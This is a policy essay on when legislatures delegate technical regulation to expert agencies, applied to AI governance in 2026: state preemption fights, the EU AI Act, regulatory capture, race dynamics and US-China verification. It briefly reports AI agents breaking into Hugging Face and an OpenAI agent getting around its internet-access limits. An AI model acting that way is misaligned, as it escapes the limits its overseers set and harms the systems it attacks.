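Legislators don't have the time or knowledge to write every technical rule themselves. In *Delegating Powers* (1999), the political scientists David Epstein and Sharyn O'Halloran argue that Congress weighs the effort of working out a policy itself against the risk that an agency will do something Congress dislikes. They found that Congress delegated more on technical subjects, and gave the executive less discretion when the president and the congressional majority came from different parties.

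Delegation also makes a government's promises more believable. A government that promises strict safety rules may want to relax them when a popular project is running late, much as one that promises low inflation may want lower interest rates before an election. An agency that politicians can't easily overrule removes some of this temptation. Legislators also delegate to avoid blame, since after an accident they would rather question a regulator at a hearing than defend their own votes.

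If these are the reasons, delegation should last longest under five conditions:

- People agree on the goal, so a technical decision doesn't reopen a political argument.
- Experts agree well enough that politicians can't simply pick the ones they like.
- Harm is visible and investigators can trace its cause, so outsiders can tell whether the agency is doing its job.
- The industry gains from common rules, as airlines do when passengers trust every aircraft.
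- The agency has enough independence and staff to refuse a powerful company.

An issue can also stay with experts because few people pay attention to it. Pepper Culpepper calls this "quiet politics" in *Quiet Politics and Business Power* (2011), a study of the rules on corporate takeovers in Europe and Japan. Managers usually got the rules they wanted as long as voters paid little attention, because officials depended on business for expertise and settled the details in working groups. Once voters cared, politicians had a reason to overrule the managers. A long period without political interference may therefore mean that regulation works well, or only that the public hasn't paid attention to it.

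Four American cases show these conditions at work, though they are too few to prove which ones matter most.

### Genetic engineering after Asilomar

In the early 1970s, biologists learned to splice genes from one organism into another, and some feared that an altered bacterium might spread disease. A group led by the biochemist Paul Berg asked colleagues in July 1974 to postpone certain experiments. In February 1975, about 140 scientists met at the Asilomar conference centre in California and agreed to resume most of the research, with stricter containment for the more dangerous experiments. The National Institutes of Health (NIH), which funded much of the work, turned the agreement into guidelines for its grant holders in June 1976.

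Politicians nearly took over from the experts. That summer the city council of Cambridge, Massachusetts, halted the riskier experiments at Harvard and MIT. In 1977 members of Congress introduced more than a dozen bills, including one from Senator Edward Kennedy to create a national commission, but none passed. The decisive change was new evidence that the weakened laboratory strain of *E. coli* was very unlikely to cause an epidemic. Most experts' views converged, Kennedy stopped pressing his bill, and NIH began to relax its guidelines in 1978.

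The Cambridge council had meanwhile asked a board of ordinary residents to study the question. After several months, the board recommended letting the research continue with a few safeguards beyond those NIH required. Public involvement therefore did not end technical regulation, and it may have made the decision easier to accept.

NIH was hardly independent, since it funded the research it regulated. This conflict of interest mattered less than it might have because the feared harm never appeared. Scientists also had good reason to want common rules, which protected them from bans that varied from city to city. Asilomar's organisers had kept biological weapons and the ethics of altering humans off the agenda, so the participants had to agree only about laboratory accidents.

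AI researchers sometimes cite Asilomar as a model. Biologists relaxed their rules as they learned that the danger was smaller than they had feared, but in AI the evidence of danger has grown. Since 2025, AI companies have reported that their models reached thresholds for dangerous abilities, and several have reported break-ins by their own agents.

### The end of the Atomic Energy Commission

The Atomic Energy Act of 1954 gave the Atomic Energy Commission two tasks, to promote nuclear power and to keep it safe. The same commissioners oversaw both, so a strict safety ruling could damage an industry they were supposed to build up.

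Few people objected while nuclear power was small. But as companies ordered dozens of large reactors in the late 1960s, the conflict became public. In July 1971 a federal court ruled that the Atomic Energy Commission (AEC) had failed to properly consider the environmental effects of new plants. In January 1972 the AEC opened hearings on whether emergency cooling would work after a large leak. Critics from the Union of Concerned Scientists questioned the agency's own specialists, some of whom testified that they doubted the official calculations.

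Those hearings did the AEC lasting damage by showing that its experts disagreed and that its leaders had played down the disagreement. Congress abolished the AEC in the Energy Reorganization Act, which President Ford signed on October 11, 1974. The NRC took over safety in January 1975, while a separate agency took over research and promotion. The oil crisis also contributed, since Congress wanted one agency for all energy research.

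Congress left decisions about reactor safety with many of the same engineers and removed their duty to promote the industry.

### The Boeing 737 MAX

The FAA has never had enough engineers to check every part of an airliner, so it lets the manufacturer's employees do much of the checking on its behalf. By 2018 about 1,500 people at Boeing did this work, and an FAA office of about 45 oversaw them. On October 5, 2018, President Trump signed a law that encouraged the FAA to delegate more.

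A Lion Air 737 MAX crashed in Indonesia 24 days later, killing 189 people. On March 10, 2019, an Ethiopian Airlines 737 MAX crashed and killed 157. In both crashes, a false reading from a single sensor caused software called MCAS to push the aircraft's nose down repeatedly. Boeing had made MCAS more powerful during development. A panel of aviation authorities from ten jurisdictions later found that the FAA knew too little about the software to assess it independently.

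Boeing's employees were also checking their own employer. According to a congressional investigation, 39% of respondents to a 2016 company survey reported possible undue pressure.

The second crash led China to ground the aircraft the next day and the EU the day after that, before the FAA acted on March 13. In December 2020 Congress required the FAA to approve the individual Boeing employees who work on its behalf, and made manufacturers disclose more about systems like MCAS. The FAA had also stopped Boeing from issuing the final safety certificates for new 737 MAX aircraft, and it began to return part of that power only in September 2025.

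Aviation met nearly all the conditions. Everyone wanted safe aircraft, two similar crashes of the 737 MAX within five months pointed to the cause, and Boeing lost billions of dollars. The exception was that the Federal Aviation Administration was too weak, which Congress corrected only after the crashes had killed 346 people.

### The Nuclear Regulatory Commission since 2025

Political pressure on an agency can also come from the president. In February 2025, Trump ordered independent agencies, including the NRC, to submit their significant rules for White House review. On May 23 he signed Executive Order 14300, which set an 18-month limit for decisions on new reactors and required a "wholesale revision" of the NRC's regulations. In June he dismissed NRC commissioner Christopher Hanson.

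The main effects became visible in the autumn of 2026. Law360's *NRC Targets Red Tape In Broad Overhaul Of Reactor Regs* describes a proposed overhaul of licensing and oversight under an order to focus on encouraging new nuclear power. National Law Review's *Navigating Nuclear* reports that new hearing rules, published on November 3, set strict deadlines for settling licence disputes. Another rule lets companies reuse test data from reactors that the Departments of Energy and Defense have already authorised.

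The NRC is also cutting back its Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards, a panel of outside experts that Congress established in 1957. The Vanguard USA's *NRC Narrows ACRS Reviews, Sets a Seven-Member Minimum* reports that the committee would no longer routinely review licence renewals or the NRC's safety research. It would also lose its right to recommend a new rule and get an answer within 90 days. The change takes effect in February 2027 unless the NRC receives significant objections.

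Staff losses may matter more than any of these rules. The White House wants to cut nearly 200 more posts, and Commissioner Bradley Crowell told Congress that the staff who had left were "the very senior, most experienced folks", as reported in FedScoop's *NRC finalizes rule allowing commercial reactor license applicants to reuse DOE, DOD*.

The NRC replies that it still reviews every application independently and that its safety requirements have not changed. Supporters of the reforms consider the old process slow and expensive, with some reason. In 2024, large majorities of both parties in Congress passed a law telling the NRC to work more efficiently. The NRC also dropped some of its proposed limits on public hearings after people objected.

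If the changes did weaken safety, the accident record would take a long time to show it. Suppose the rate of core damage rose tenfold, from one in 10,000 reactor-years to one in 1,000. The 94 American reactors would still have about a 62% chance of getting through five years without such an accident. A president can therefore weaken a safety agency with little political damage, because the benefits of faster licensing appear within a few years and the added risk may stay hidden for decades. Delegation was meant to protect against this temptation. Under the order, the regulator is also supposed to encourage the industry, which is close to the arrangement Congress ended in 1974.

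### Washington against the states

The United States has no AI agency that the White House could weaken in this way. The only binding duties specific to frontier models come from the states, and the administration and its allies in Congress have tried several times to override them. The table draws on Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* and *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (both 2026), Quinlan's *GOP lawmakers try again to preempt state enforcement of AI laws* (2025), and Kelley's *Lawmakers propose AI framework that would preempt state laws for 3 years* (2026).

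| Date | Attempt | Result |
|---|---|---|
| July 2025 | A ten-year moratorium on state AI laws, in a budget bill | The Senate removed it by 99 votes to 1 |
| November 2025 | New Republican language to block enforcement of state laws | Congress left it out of the annual defence bill |
| December 2025 | An executive order that set up a task force to sue states and withheld some broadband money from those with "onerous" laws | Colorado replaced its AI law before a court had ruled on the challenges to it |
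| June 2026 | A draft from members of both parties that would override state laws for three years | 203 state legislators objected, and a narrower bill followed in July |

The administration has opposed Republican bills too. In February 2026, a White House office told the leader of Utah's Senate that it was "categorically opposed" to a Republican's bill similar to California's law. Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026) reports that the bill had cleared a House committee without dissent but then died in the Senate. Its sponsor, Doug Fiefia, later unseated a state senator with nearly 70% of the primary vote.

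Large companies would benefit from a single national rule because they would otherwise have to comply with many state laws. The Computer & Communications Industry Association, a trade group, claims that overriding state laws would save the federal government $600 billion by 2035, but the estimate depends on the group's own assumptions about how quickly AI would spread. Companies disagree about how strict the national rule should be. Anthropic drafted a bill that would let a judge block a model, while the White House sought a "minimally burdensome" standard in its March 2026 framework.

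On September 29, 2026, Trump and the heads of six companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, signed a voluntary agreement called the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The Associated Press's *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (2026) describes commitments to internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee. None of these commitments are legally enforceable. At Boeing, company employees did the checking, but the FAA could still ground the aircraft. The accord gives no agency a comparable power.

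### The midterms and the veto

Congress had no more success with binding rules. In September 2026, some House Democrats wanted the Speaker to delay a recess until lawmakers had passed AI safeguards, according to CBS News' *As AI rhetoric heats up, Congress stalls on action*. The Senate blocked a bill by Republican John Kennedy that would have required developers to build in a way to shut their systems down, according to *What Trump has said about AI kill switch as Democrats take Congress* (Giella, 2026).

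On November 3 the Democrats won both chambers. They gained nine Senate seats, the most in a midterm since 1958, and will hold 56 of 100 (KSL, *Democrats flipped 9 US Senate seats*). They will also hold at least 259 of the 435 House seats (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026, *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*).

AI was a prominent issue for voters. In NBC's exit poll, two-thirds said AI would do society more harm than good. In the same poll, 65% of Democrats and 39% of Republicans called AI and data centres a crucial or major factor in their vote, according to MeriTalk's *Democrats Eye Stronger AI Oversight in 120th Congress*. By Culpepper's reasoning, this prominence should make it harder for companies to settle the rules in private.

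But voters may not have been thinking about catastrophes. Chow's *How AI Backlash Shaped the 2026 Midterms* (2026) stresses opposition to data centres, which 43 cities voted to restrict. *The 2026 Midterms And AI* (2026), by the law firm WilmerHale, lists jobs, electricity bills and children's use of chatbots as campaign issues. A politician could respond to all of these concerns without doing anything about pathogens or loss of control.

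The new majority can't pass much without Republicans. Even if every Democrat votes in favour, a bill needs four Republican senators to reach the 60 votes that end a filibuster. Overriding a veto takes two-thirds of each chamber, which would require 11 Republican senators and about 31 Republican representatives. Trump told the New York Times that he had "total veto power" but was open to good ideas, according to Boston 25 News' *Election 2026* (2026).

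Writing for the Cato Institute, Londono (2026) hopes in *The New Congress Has a Unique Opportunity for a Sensible Approach* that the threat of a veto will lead to light rules that address the main concerns without slowing innovation. Rob Wiblin, a podcaster who wants much stricter rules, thinks a bill that could survive a veto might be too weak to be useful. He puts more hope in spending bills, which are hard for a president to reject, and in making company staff testify under oath.

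Congress can do some of this immediately. House Democrats have already asked five AI companies to report safety incidents within 48 hours, according to National Law Review's *Blue Wave, New AI Rules?*. But Jones Walker's *AI After The Midterms, Or "What Divided Government Changes For Companies* (2026) notes that the election leaves in place the administration's existing orders and its task force against state laws.

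Epstein and O'Halloran's finding suggests another obstacle. Trump would appoint the head of any federal AI agency that Congress created in 2027, and the White House could review the agency's rules as it now reviews the NRC's. Democrats may therefore prefer laws that leave him little discretion. One draft by Representative Lori Trahan would let people sue developers for harm that their AI systems cause. Courts could enforce such a law whoever was president, but it would do little to stop a dangerous model before release.

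### Europe delegated first

The European Parliament approved the AI Act in March 2024 by 523 votes to 46, more than two years before AI agents broke into Hugging Face. The AI Office could begin enforcing the law's duties on frontier models three weeks after that attack, on a date the law had already set, so European legislators did not have to agree on new powers in the middle of a scandal.

Delegating early did not end the political pressure. In September 2024 a report for the Commission by Mario Draghi, a former Italian prime minister, warned that heavy regulation was holding back Europe's technology companies. In July 2025 the heads of more than 40 European companies, including Airbus, ASML and the AI developer Mistral, asked for a two-year pause. The American government also objected to Europe's technology rules. The Commission at first refused the pause, but in November 2025 it proposed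 delaying the duties on "high-risk" systems. It also had a practical reason for the delay, because the standards that companies were supposed to follow were late.

The delay became law in July 2026. National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) gives the new dates as December 2027 for some systems and August 2028 for others. The original date for most of them was August 2026.

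The companies had wanted the pause to cover general-purpose models too, but the duties on those models took effect on time. This is plausibly because the high-risk rules affect thousands of European businesses, while the frontier rules affect only a handful of developers, most of them American. If so, the frontier rules avoided a delay partly because they had fewer opponents in Europe, which could change if a European developer became successful.

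The AI Office also has limited independence because it is part of the European Commission, a political body that wants Europe to build more of its own AI. The office has some responsibility for encouraging this, so it could develop the same conflict of interest as the AEC, though there is no known case yet of this affecting a safety decision.

### When the companies know the most

The economist George Stigler argued in 1971 that industries usually obtain the regulation they want and that it works mainly for their benefit, an outcome known as regulatory capture. AI seems especially exposed to it, because a few companies hold the models and test results and employ many of the specialists. That could help them weaken a rule, or win support for one that mainly burdens smaller rivals.

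Kevin Wei and colleagues interviewed 17 experts on AI policy for *How Do AI Companies "Fine-Tune" Policy?* (2024). Fifteen said the industry uses agenda-setting, which means influencing which problems governments discuss. The experts mostly feared that regulatory capture would lead to weak rules or none. These are opinions, not measurements of influence, but records of meetings suggest that companies at least have much better access than anyone else. Corporate Europe Observatory, a group that campaigns against corporate lobbying, counted 97 meetings about AI with senior European Commission officials in 2023. Industry took part in 84 of them and academics in one.

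Access to officials may matter most after a law has passed, when public attention moves on. The 2010 American law that followed the financial crisis included the Volcker rule, which limits banks' trading with their own money. The law professor Kimberly Krawiec studied the meetings that agencies held while working out the rule's details and found that about 93% were with the financial industry and its lawyers. An AI agency writing rules about acceptable test evidence would probably also meet mostly with industry, because few voters will follow an argument about how to score a model's attempts to cheat.

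Companies and their investors have also spent heavily on elections. Leading the Future, a political fund backed by the investor Marc Andreessen and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, spent at least $54 million in the midterms to promote light regulation. Public First, which has support from Anthropic and wants stricter rules, spent over $63 million. NDTV Profit's *AI Safety Advocates Make Gains After $110 Million Midterm Fight* reports that 41 of Leading the Future's 48 candidates won, compared with 10 of Public First's 17.

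Those totals make Leading the Future look more successful than it was, because it backed many candidates in safe seats. White (2026), in *Crypto and AI’s $250 million election goes sideways*, found that the side favoured by crypto and AI funds lost nine of the 12 competitive races called by the next morning. The money has swayed voters less than the companies hoped, but it may still buy access to the winners. That access is useful for blocking a bill, which is easier than passing one.

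The usual reply is that rules need the industry's expertise. If regulators had ignored Boeing's engineers, they would have understood the 737 MAX even less, and outside investigators could study the Hugging Face attack only because OpenAI gave them access. Daniel Carpenter and David Moss caution in *Preventing Regulatory Capture* (2014) that people often allege capture whenever a company likes a rule, but that a convincing case has to show that the company's efforts moved the rule away from the public interest. By that standard, Anthropic's support for California's disclosure law is not evidence of capture.

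The reply justifies consulting companies, as long as officials can check what the companies tell them. The FAA had lost much of that ability by 2018. Disagreement between companies could help, because an agency can ask one company to criticise another's evidence. It won't help when they all want the same thing, such as freedom to use AI in their own research.

### Which conditions AI meets

AI policy in late 2026 meets some of the conditions for lasting delegation, and Europe comes closer than the United States.

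| Condition | United States | European Union |
|---|---|---|
| Agreement on the goal | Partly, because both parties have members who want safeguards but the president rejects binding ones | Mostly, since the goal has been law since 2024 |
| Agreement among experts | Fairly good on cyberattacks, poor on loss of control | The same |
| Visible harm with a known cause | Yes for several break-ins, no for anything catastrophic | The same |
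| An industry that gains from common rules | Yes, though companies disagree about how strict they should be | Partly, since some European companies wanted a pause |
| An independent agency with enough staff | No | Partly, since the AI Office has legal powers but belongs to the Commission |

The condition about visible harm is weaker than the break-ins suggest. In November 2026, outages disrupted Microsoft, the FAA and other organisations, and many people suspected AI or a cyberattack. Officials concluded that there had been no attack. People could see the disruption, but most had to trust the government about its cause. A regulator would face the same problem after a serious AI accident, especially if only the developer had the records.

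Disagreement among experts is harder to fix than a shortage of staff. Suppose an agency refused to approve a model worth billions of dollars because its specialists feared a loss of control. The developer could easily find respected researchers who called the danger speculative, and a president who wanted the model released could cite them. The agency could defend its refusal much more easily if its testers had watched the model break into a well-protected system.

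Congress could do more about the agency that would review AI models. The obvious candidate is the former AI Safety Institute, which has been renamed twice since 2025 and is now the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence. WilmerHale expects lawmakers to ask how changes in its leadership and staff have affected its capacity and independence. The center is part of the Commerce Department, whose job is to help American business, and its name now includes "advancing innovation." Giving it the power to refuse a model without changing this would recreate the conflict of interest at the Atomic Energy Commission, which both promoted and regulated nuclear power.

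Wiblin expects Congress to override the president only after another shock at least as alarming as the Hugging Face attack. By then, he thinks, many of the legislators involved would be new to the subject, and an angry public might welcome rules that hurt AI companies. A licensing system takes years to build, whereas a ban on superintelligence would be easy to explain to voters in a week. After the 737 MAX crashes, Congress could strengthen an agency that had certified aircraft for decades, but it has no AI agency with similar experience.

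## Competition between companies and between states

Even an experienced American agency could not apply its rules to every major AI developer. A rule that slows one company may let a rival overtake it, possibly one in China. Companies cite this risk when they decline to slow down alone, as do governments when they decline to require a slowdown.

### Why careful developers might race

In a hypothetical example, two developers, A and B, each choose whether to be careful or race. The first to build a valuable system wins 100 points. If both make the same choice, each has a 50% chance of winning, but if only one races, it wins. Each racer adds 20 percentage points to the chance of a catastrophe, in which A and B would each lose 100 points. The table shows their expected points, with A's first.

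| | B is careful | B races |
|---|---|---|
| A is careful | 50, 50 | −20, 80 |
| A races | 80, −20 | 10, 10 |

Suppose two AI developers, A and B, each choose whether to race or be careful. If both are careful, each gets 50 points, and if both race, each gets 10. If only one races, it gets 80 and the other loses 20. Each does better by racing whatever the other does, so both race, even though both would be better off if both were careful. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma. Developers can end up in one even if they fully accept that racing is dangerous, and the same reasoning applies to two states.

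A penalty of more than 30 points for racing would make care the better choice in both columns. It has to apply to both developers, because if it applies only to A, B races and A ends up with −20. It also has to be enforceable. If inspectors catch a racer only one time in four, the penalty must exceed 120 points to have the same effect. Reducing the prize to below 40 points would also work, because the extra danger of racing would then outweigh the extra chance of winning.

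The result also depends on how much each developer believes racing raises the risk of catastrophe. If each developer stood to lose more than 250 points in a catastrophe, neither would gain by racing, even without a rule. But a developer who thought racing raised the risk by only two percentage points would still race unless the loss exceeded 2,500 points.

Real competition is less stark than in the table. The second-best AI company can still earn billions, so coming first is worth less than the whole market. Companies also compete repeatedly, so one can stay careful as long as it sees its rival doing the same. This strategy works less well if a single burst of racing could produce a permanent lead, as some governments fear.

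A national regulator can inspect and penalize companies within its borders. It also has some leverage over foreign companies that want to sell there, as the EU does over American developers. But American officials cannot audit a Chinese laboratory without China's consent, and American laws do not make a military lead less valuable to the Chinese government.

### Pledges and pauses in 2026

In February 2026, Anthropic withdrew its pledge to pause development if its safeguards were inadequate. The pledge was part of its Responsible Scaling Policy, which sets out the safeguards its models need as they become more capable. Under the rewritten policy, Anthropic would no longer pause for this reason if it lacked a significant lead over its competitors.

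The change makes sense given the table. If a company stops while a less careful rival continues, it loses its position and is still exposed to the danger. But the new policy removes the reason to expect a pause when competition is closest, which is probably when companies are most tempted to cut corners.

The companies' conduct that summer is evidence that they can slow down despite competition. After the attack on Hugging Face, OpenAI paused part of its reinforcement learning for two weeks and kept its largest planned training run on hold until August 28. Anthropic stopped its external cybersecurity evaluations and paused its riskier training environments for several weeks. On September 20 an OpenAI agent got around limits on its internet access. OpenAI then paused other training, testing and tool use for its most capable models, and later shelved the October release of GPT-6.1 Astra.

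Neither company waited for the other to agree. OpenAI paused even though Anthropic had released Claude Opus 5.5 two days after the September incident. One explanation is that the attacks had made carelessness riskier for the companies themselves, through lawsuits, lost trust and possible new laws. If so, the pauses show that a company will slow down when it expects an accident to harm its own interests. They are weaker evidence that it would slow down for a danger that falls mostly on other people, or for years instead of weeks.

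### A proposal to slow down together

On September 12, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei (2026), wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that companies should improve their models more slowly so that safety work could keep up. He warned that commercial incentives could produce a "race to the bottom". Diario TI's *Amodei pide leyes para frenar la IA de frontera* summarises the three steps he proposed. First, companies would accept embedded evaluators, who are outside experts working inside the company. Second, democratic governments and the industry would regulate the pace together. Third, the United States would coordinate with China on safety while keeping its export controls.

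*AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* (Berkowitz, 2026) reports that the four biggest AI companies endorsed a slower pace within nine hours. Employees made their own appeal in a letter, "Pacing the Frontier". But *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* (Huamani and Chan, 2026) lists obstacles to acting on the agreement, including competition with China, opposition from President Trump and the pursuit of profit. Jensen Huang, then head of the chipmaker Nvidia, which sells the equipment for training new models, also disagreed with the call to slow down.

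Competition law creates another difficulty, because a court might treat an agreement between rivals to slow down as a cartel. UA.News' *OpenAI 和 Anthropic 提议放缓人工智能的发展* reports that OpenAI asked members of Congress whether a joint slowdown would be legal. A statute requiring every company to slow down would avoid this problem and provide the penalty that a voluntary agreement lacks.

Amodei asked for such a statute on November 30 in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), which proposes principles for a federal law covering only the leading developers. Diario TI reports that regulators could block training or release if a model's abilities exceeded its safeguards. A company would also have to wait 60 to 90 days before using a much more capable model to develop its successors, except for safety work.

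The waiting period would put a company at little disadvantage if its rivals had to wait too. If only one of two companies follows the rule, though, the other can catch up. When both normally produce a new generation of models every 120 days, a 90-day wait stretches the careful company's cycle to 210 days, and a rival that began one generation behind would catch up after 280 days. This is a pessimistic case, since the careful company could prepare data and chips during the wait, but it shows why Amodei wants the rule to be compulsory.

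Anthropic has started with a voluntary wait of 14 days. It also delayed the first stage of training its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January, although smaller research projects continued. Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker* points out that nobody outside the company saw the original date or can check when training starts. The post still argues that some delay was real, because Anthropic disclosed one of more than a month in its share prospectus, where a false statement carries legal risk. The prospectus also warned that safety measures could slow Anthropic's progress relative to competitors. Anthropic raised $81 billion when it listed its shares on November 19, and its new shareholders may not accept long delays that rivals don't share.

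David Sacks, co-chair of the president's science and technology council, called Amodei's plan regulatory capture, because large companies can absorb the fixed costs of compliance more easily than small ones. Amodei would exempt smaller companies, which partly answers this objection, but he doesn't say what level of computing power or capability would bring a developer under the law. A start-up therefore can't yet tell whether it would be exempt.

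Other critics think Amodei asks for too little. Zvi Mowshowitz argues in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* that Anthropic's strategy of setting a good example at the frontier also encourages others to race there. Writing for the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, Eli Lifland (2026) argues in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”* that making the risk very small would take many years of slower development. America's lead over China is much shorter than that, so he thinks a domestic slowdown probably won't be enough. He would pause AI research as soon as possible and try to negotiate an international agreement, then resume slowly if China refused.

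The strength of Lifland's objection depends on how long safety work takes. The United States could perhaps wait alone for six months if that were enough to fix a particular weakness in monitoring, but not for ten years if researchers needed that long to learn how to control superintelligence. Either way, Amodei's law would help American companies believe each other's promises.

*AI leaders beg* (Ya Libnan, 2026), a reprint of an Axios article, reports that by early December the calls for restraint had produced no new laws and no real enforcement. That is right about Congress but overlooks California's lawsuit against OpenAI. It also reports that many employees at OpenAI and Anthropic believe their companies can no longer safely release their most powerful internal models, and that some want to stop training new ones.

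### What national-security language does to regulation

When officials think of AI as a contest with an enemy, they see three months of safety testing as three months given to China. In November, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said that American laboratories needed to keep their lead as the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models (The Straits Times, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*). Officials may also classify the evidence, which keeps independent experts from checking it. National security powers also give them wide discretion, as the June letter to Anthropic showed.

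Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells studied how Americans talk about AI as a security issue, using 25 texts from government bodies, technical and scientific organisations, and the media. They labelled passages with 30 codes, such as "risk", "adversary" and "regulation", then counted how often the codes appeared and which appeared together. The government texts used the language of both threats and risk.

"Regulation" appeared together with "risk" 66 times but with "adversary" only once. Two official documents show the contrast most clearly.

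| Document | Share of codes about regulation | Share about militarization |
|---|---|---|
| President Biden's executive order on AI, 2023 | 20.3% | 1.6% |
| National Security Commission on AI, 2019 | 3.3% | 10.7% |

The commission's report also mentions China 696 times. Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells attribute much of the difference to the institutions' roles, since a security commission's job is to look for threats. Party politics could also explain it, since most of the threat-based documents date from Trump's first term and most of the risk-based ones from Biden's, but the researchers consider this evidence inconclusive. They could hardly separate the two explanations using only 25 texts, chosen for their influence.

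They conclude that the language of risk supports steadier and more cooperative rules than the language of threats. This is plausible, because a rule justified by an emergency loses its justification when the emergency passes. But their counts measure how people talk, and they did not compare how long different rules lasted. Biden's order, one of their own examples, relied heavily on risk language, yet Trump revoked it on his first day back in office, less than 15 months after Biden signed it. A statute would have been harder to remove, whichever language it used.

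### Why great powers fail to act together

Scholars use the term "macrosecuritization" for treating something as a threat to a group much larger than one nation, such as humanity. In a 2023 doctoral thesis at the University of Toronto, Nathan Sears asked why great powers so often fail to act on such threats. Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells summarise his answer: great powers can agree when they see humanity as what needs protecting, but when each thinks mainly of its own security, rivalry leads them to put national power first. Sears considered this the main reason past attempts had failed.

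Competition between states helped prevent international control of the atomic bomb. After 1945, leading scientists and many politicians wanted such control. The United States proposed an international authority in 1946 but meant to keep its bombs until the controls were working. The Soviet Union wanted the bombs destroyed first. Each feared that it would hold back while the other armed, and both built large arsenals.

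A later article in the *European Journal of International Relations* builds on Sears's work to explain why nuclear weapons still exist. When the bomb was new, people disagreed about whether it threatened humanity. By the time most recognised the danger, armies and alliances depended on the weapons, and they had become hard to give up. Philosophers of technology call this the Collingridge dilemma, in which a technology is easiest to control before people understand its effects.

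Nuclear deterrence also spreads its danger over a long period. If the chance of nuclear war were 1% a year, the risk would be about 4% over a president's four-year term and 63% over a century. Each government may think the risk worth taking and leave the problem to the next one.

AI could become entrenched, as nuclear weapons have, if hospitals, banks and armies come to depend on systems that nobody fully controls. The comparison is imperfect because some researchers expect the danger from superintelligence to pass once people learn to control it, whereas the danger from nuclear weapons has no such end point. But people might have to solve the control problem repeatedly, since methods that worked on one model could fail on the next.

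Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells object to treating national security only as an obstacle. A government that fears AI-assisted biological weapons might require DNA companies to screen their orders, which would protect people in other countries too. Rules meant to stop China from copying American models could also keep those models from terrorists. A national security department already has money and staff, whereas a new international body would have to find both.

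Biological weapons provide the best historical example. The United States renounced its programme in 1969, partly because it did not want the technology to spread to its adversaries. National interest was enough to produce the Biological Weapons Convention, which opened for signature in 1972, but not to make every member obey it. The convention had no system of inspections, and the Soviet Union secretly ran an enormous weapons programme after joining.

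### What inspectors could check

Nuclear inspection works as well as it does because a bomb needs uranium or plutonium that inspectors can weigh. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) treats 8 kilograms of plutonium as roughly enough to make a bomb. Countries declare what they hold, and inspectors check the declarations against their own measurements. Inspectors also seal containers, install cameras and take swabs that can reveal traces of undeclared enrichment.

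Inspectors can still miss a secret site. Iraq pursued a bomb in the 1980s while the IAEA was inspecting its declared facilities. The agency later gained wider powers, but only in countries that accepted them. It also cannot force a country to keep admitting inspectors. North Korea expelled them in 2002 and tested a bomb four years later.

The International Atomic Energy Agency is an imperfect model for an AI agreement between the United States and China, because it mainly checks that countries without nuclear weapons don't make them. Rival powers have inspected each other under separate treaties. After the United States and the Soviet Union agreed in 1987 to eliminate a class of missiles, each stationed inspectors outside one of the other's missile factories. An AI agreement would probably need that kind of mutual access.

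Inspectors of AI would have several physical things to examine.

| Object | What inspectors could check | What they could miss |
|---|---|---|
| Advanced chips | Sales records and serial numbers, since few companies make these chips | Smuggled chips, or computing that a company rents abroad |
| Data centres | Size, cooling and electricity use, partly from satellite images | Small sites, and whether a large one is training a model or serving customers |
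| Training runs | Records of the computing and saved copies of the model | Undeclared runs, and better methods that need less computing |

The computer scientist Yonadav Shavit proposed a way to check training runs in 2023. Chips would occasionally save a record of the model they were training, and the developer would keep a full account of the training. Inspectors could take some chips, repeat part of the training and see whether the results matched the account.

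Inspectors could examine a random sample of chips instead of every one. If a developer secretly used 5% of its chips for a forbidden run, a random sample of 60 would include at least one of those chips about 95% of the time (1 − 0.95^60). This holds only if every chip is on the inspectors' list and nobody has tampered with the records. Neither assumption is safe, so inspectors would also have to track chips from the factory and protect the recording equipment.

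A limit on computing would be easier to verify than a promise to build safe AI. Inspectors could measure how many operations a training run took without agreeing on how dangerous the model was. A treaty that required "adequate safeguards" would again lack an agreed standard for what is safe enough, this time between governments that distrust each other. Companies and armies would also worry that inspectors might steal their models' weights or learn how they had trained them.

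### What the US-China dialogue has produced

American and Chinese officials met in Geneva in May 2024 to discuss AI. Brookings' *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks* calls the meeting a mismatch, because the Americans sent technical experts while the Chinese delegation included political and foreign policy officials. Geopolitechs' *China Announces New U.S.-China AI Dialogue After Trump Visit* describes the Chinese side as more interested in stabilising relations in general and the American side as more focused on managing specific risks.

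The United States and China tried again in 2026. The American proposal for an AI incident alert system left out export controls on chips, according to Stanciuc's *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China* (2026). On September 25, the White House announced a regular dialogue and a channel for reporting AI incidents, and China confirmed both the next day. The Russian state news agency Sputnik reports in *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026) that in November Bessent said he also expected the countries to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release.

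Paul Triolo, a specialist in Chinese technology policy, told VOA for *US, China plan AI incident channel* that both countries would first have to require their own companies to report serious incidents. They would then need to agree on which incidents justified a warning. Without such a report, Washington could not have warned Australia about the Medicare breach, which OpenAI took about four weeks to disclose to Australia. No federal law yet requires companies to report these incidents.

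Trump and China's leader, Xi Jinping, met again in Shenzhen on November 19. Bessent said afterwards that they had agreed humans should always take part in military decisions that use AI. Trump also announced "joint guardrails", but KJZZ's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026) found no details about what these would be or when the countries would negotiate them. Udinmwen's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (2026) reports that neither government has explained how the military promise would work in practice.

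Three days before the Shenzhen meeting, the US Commerce Department tightened limits on China's access to advanced chips, including those that Chinese companies rent abroad. The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China's best option to contain chip row* reports that China threatened countermeasures. The US limits may slow Chinese developers and give American ones more time for safety work. They also give China a reason to build its own chips, which foreign inspectors would find harder to track.

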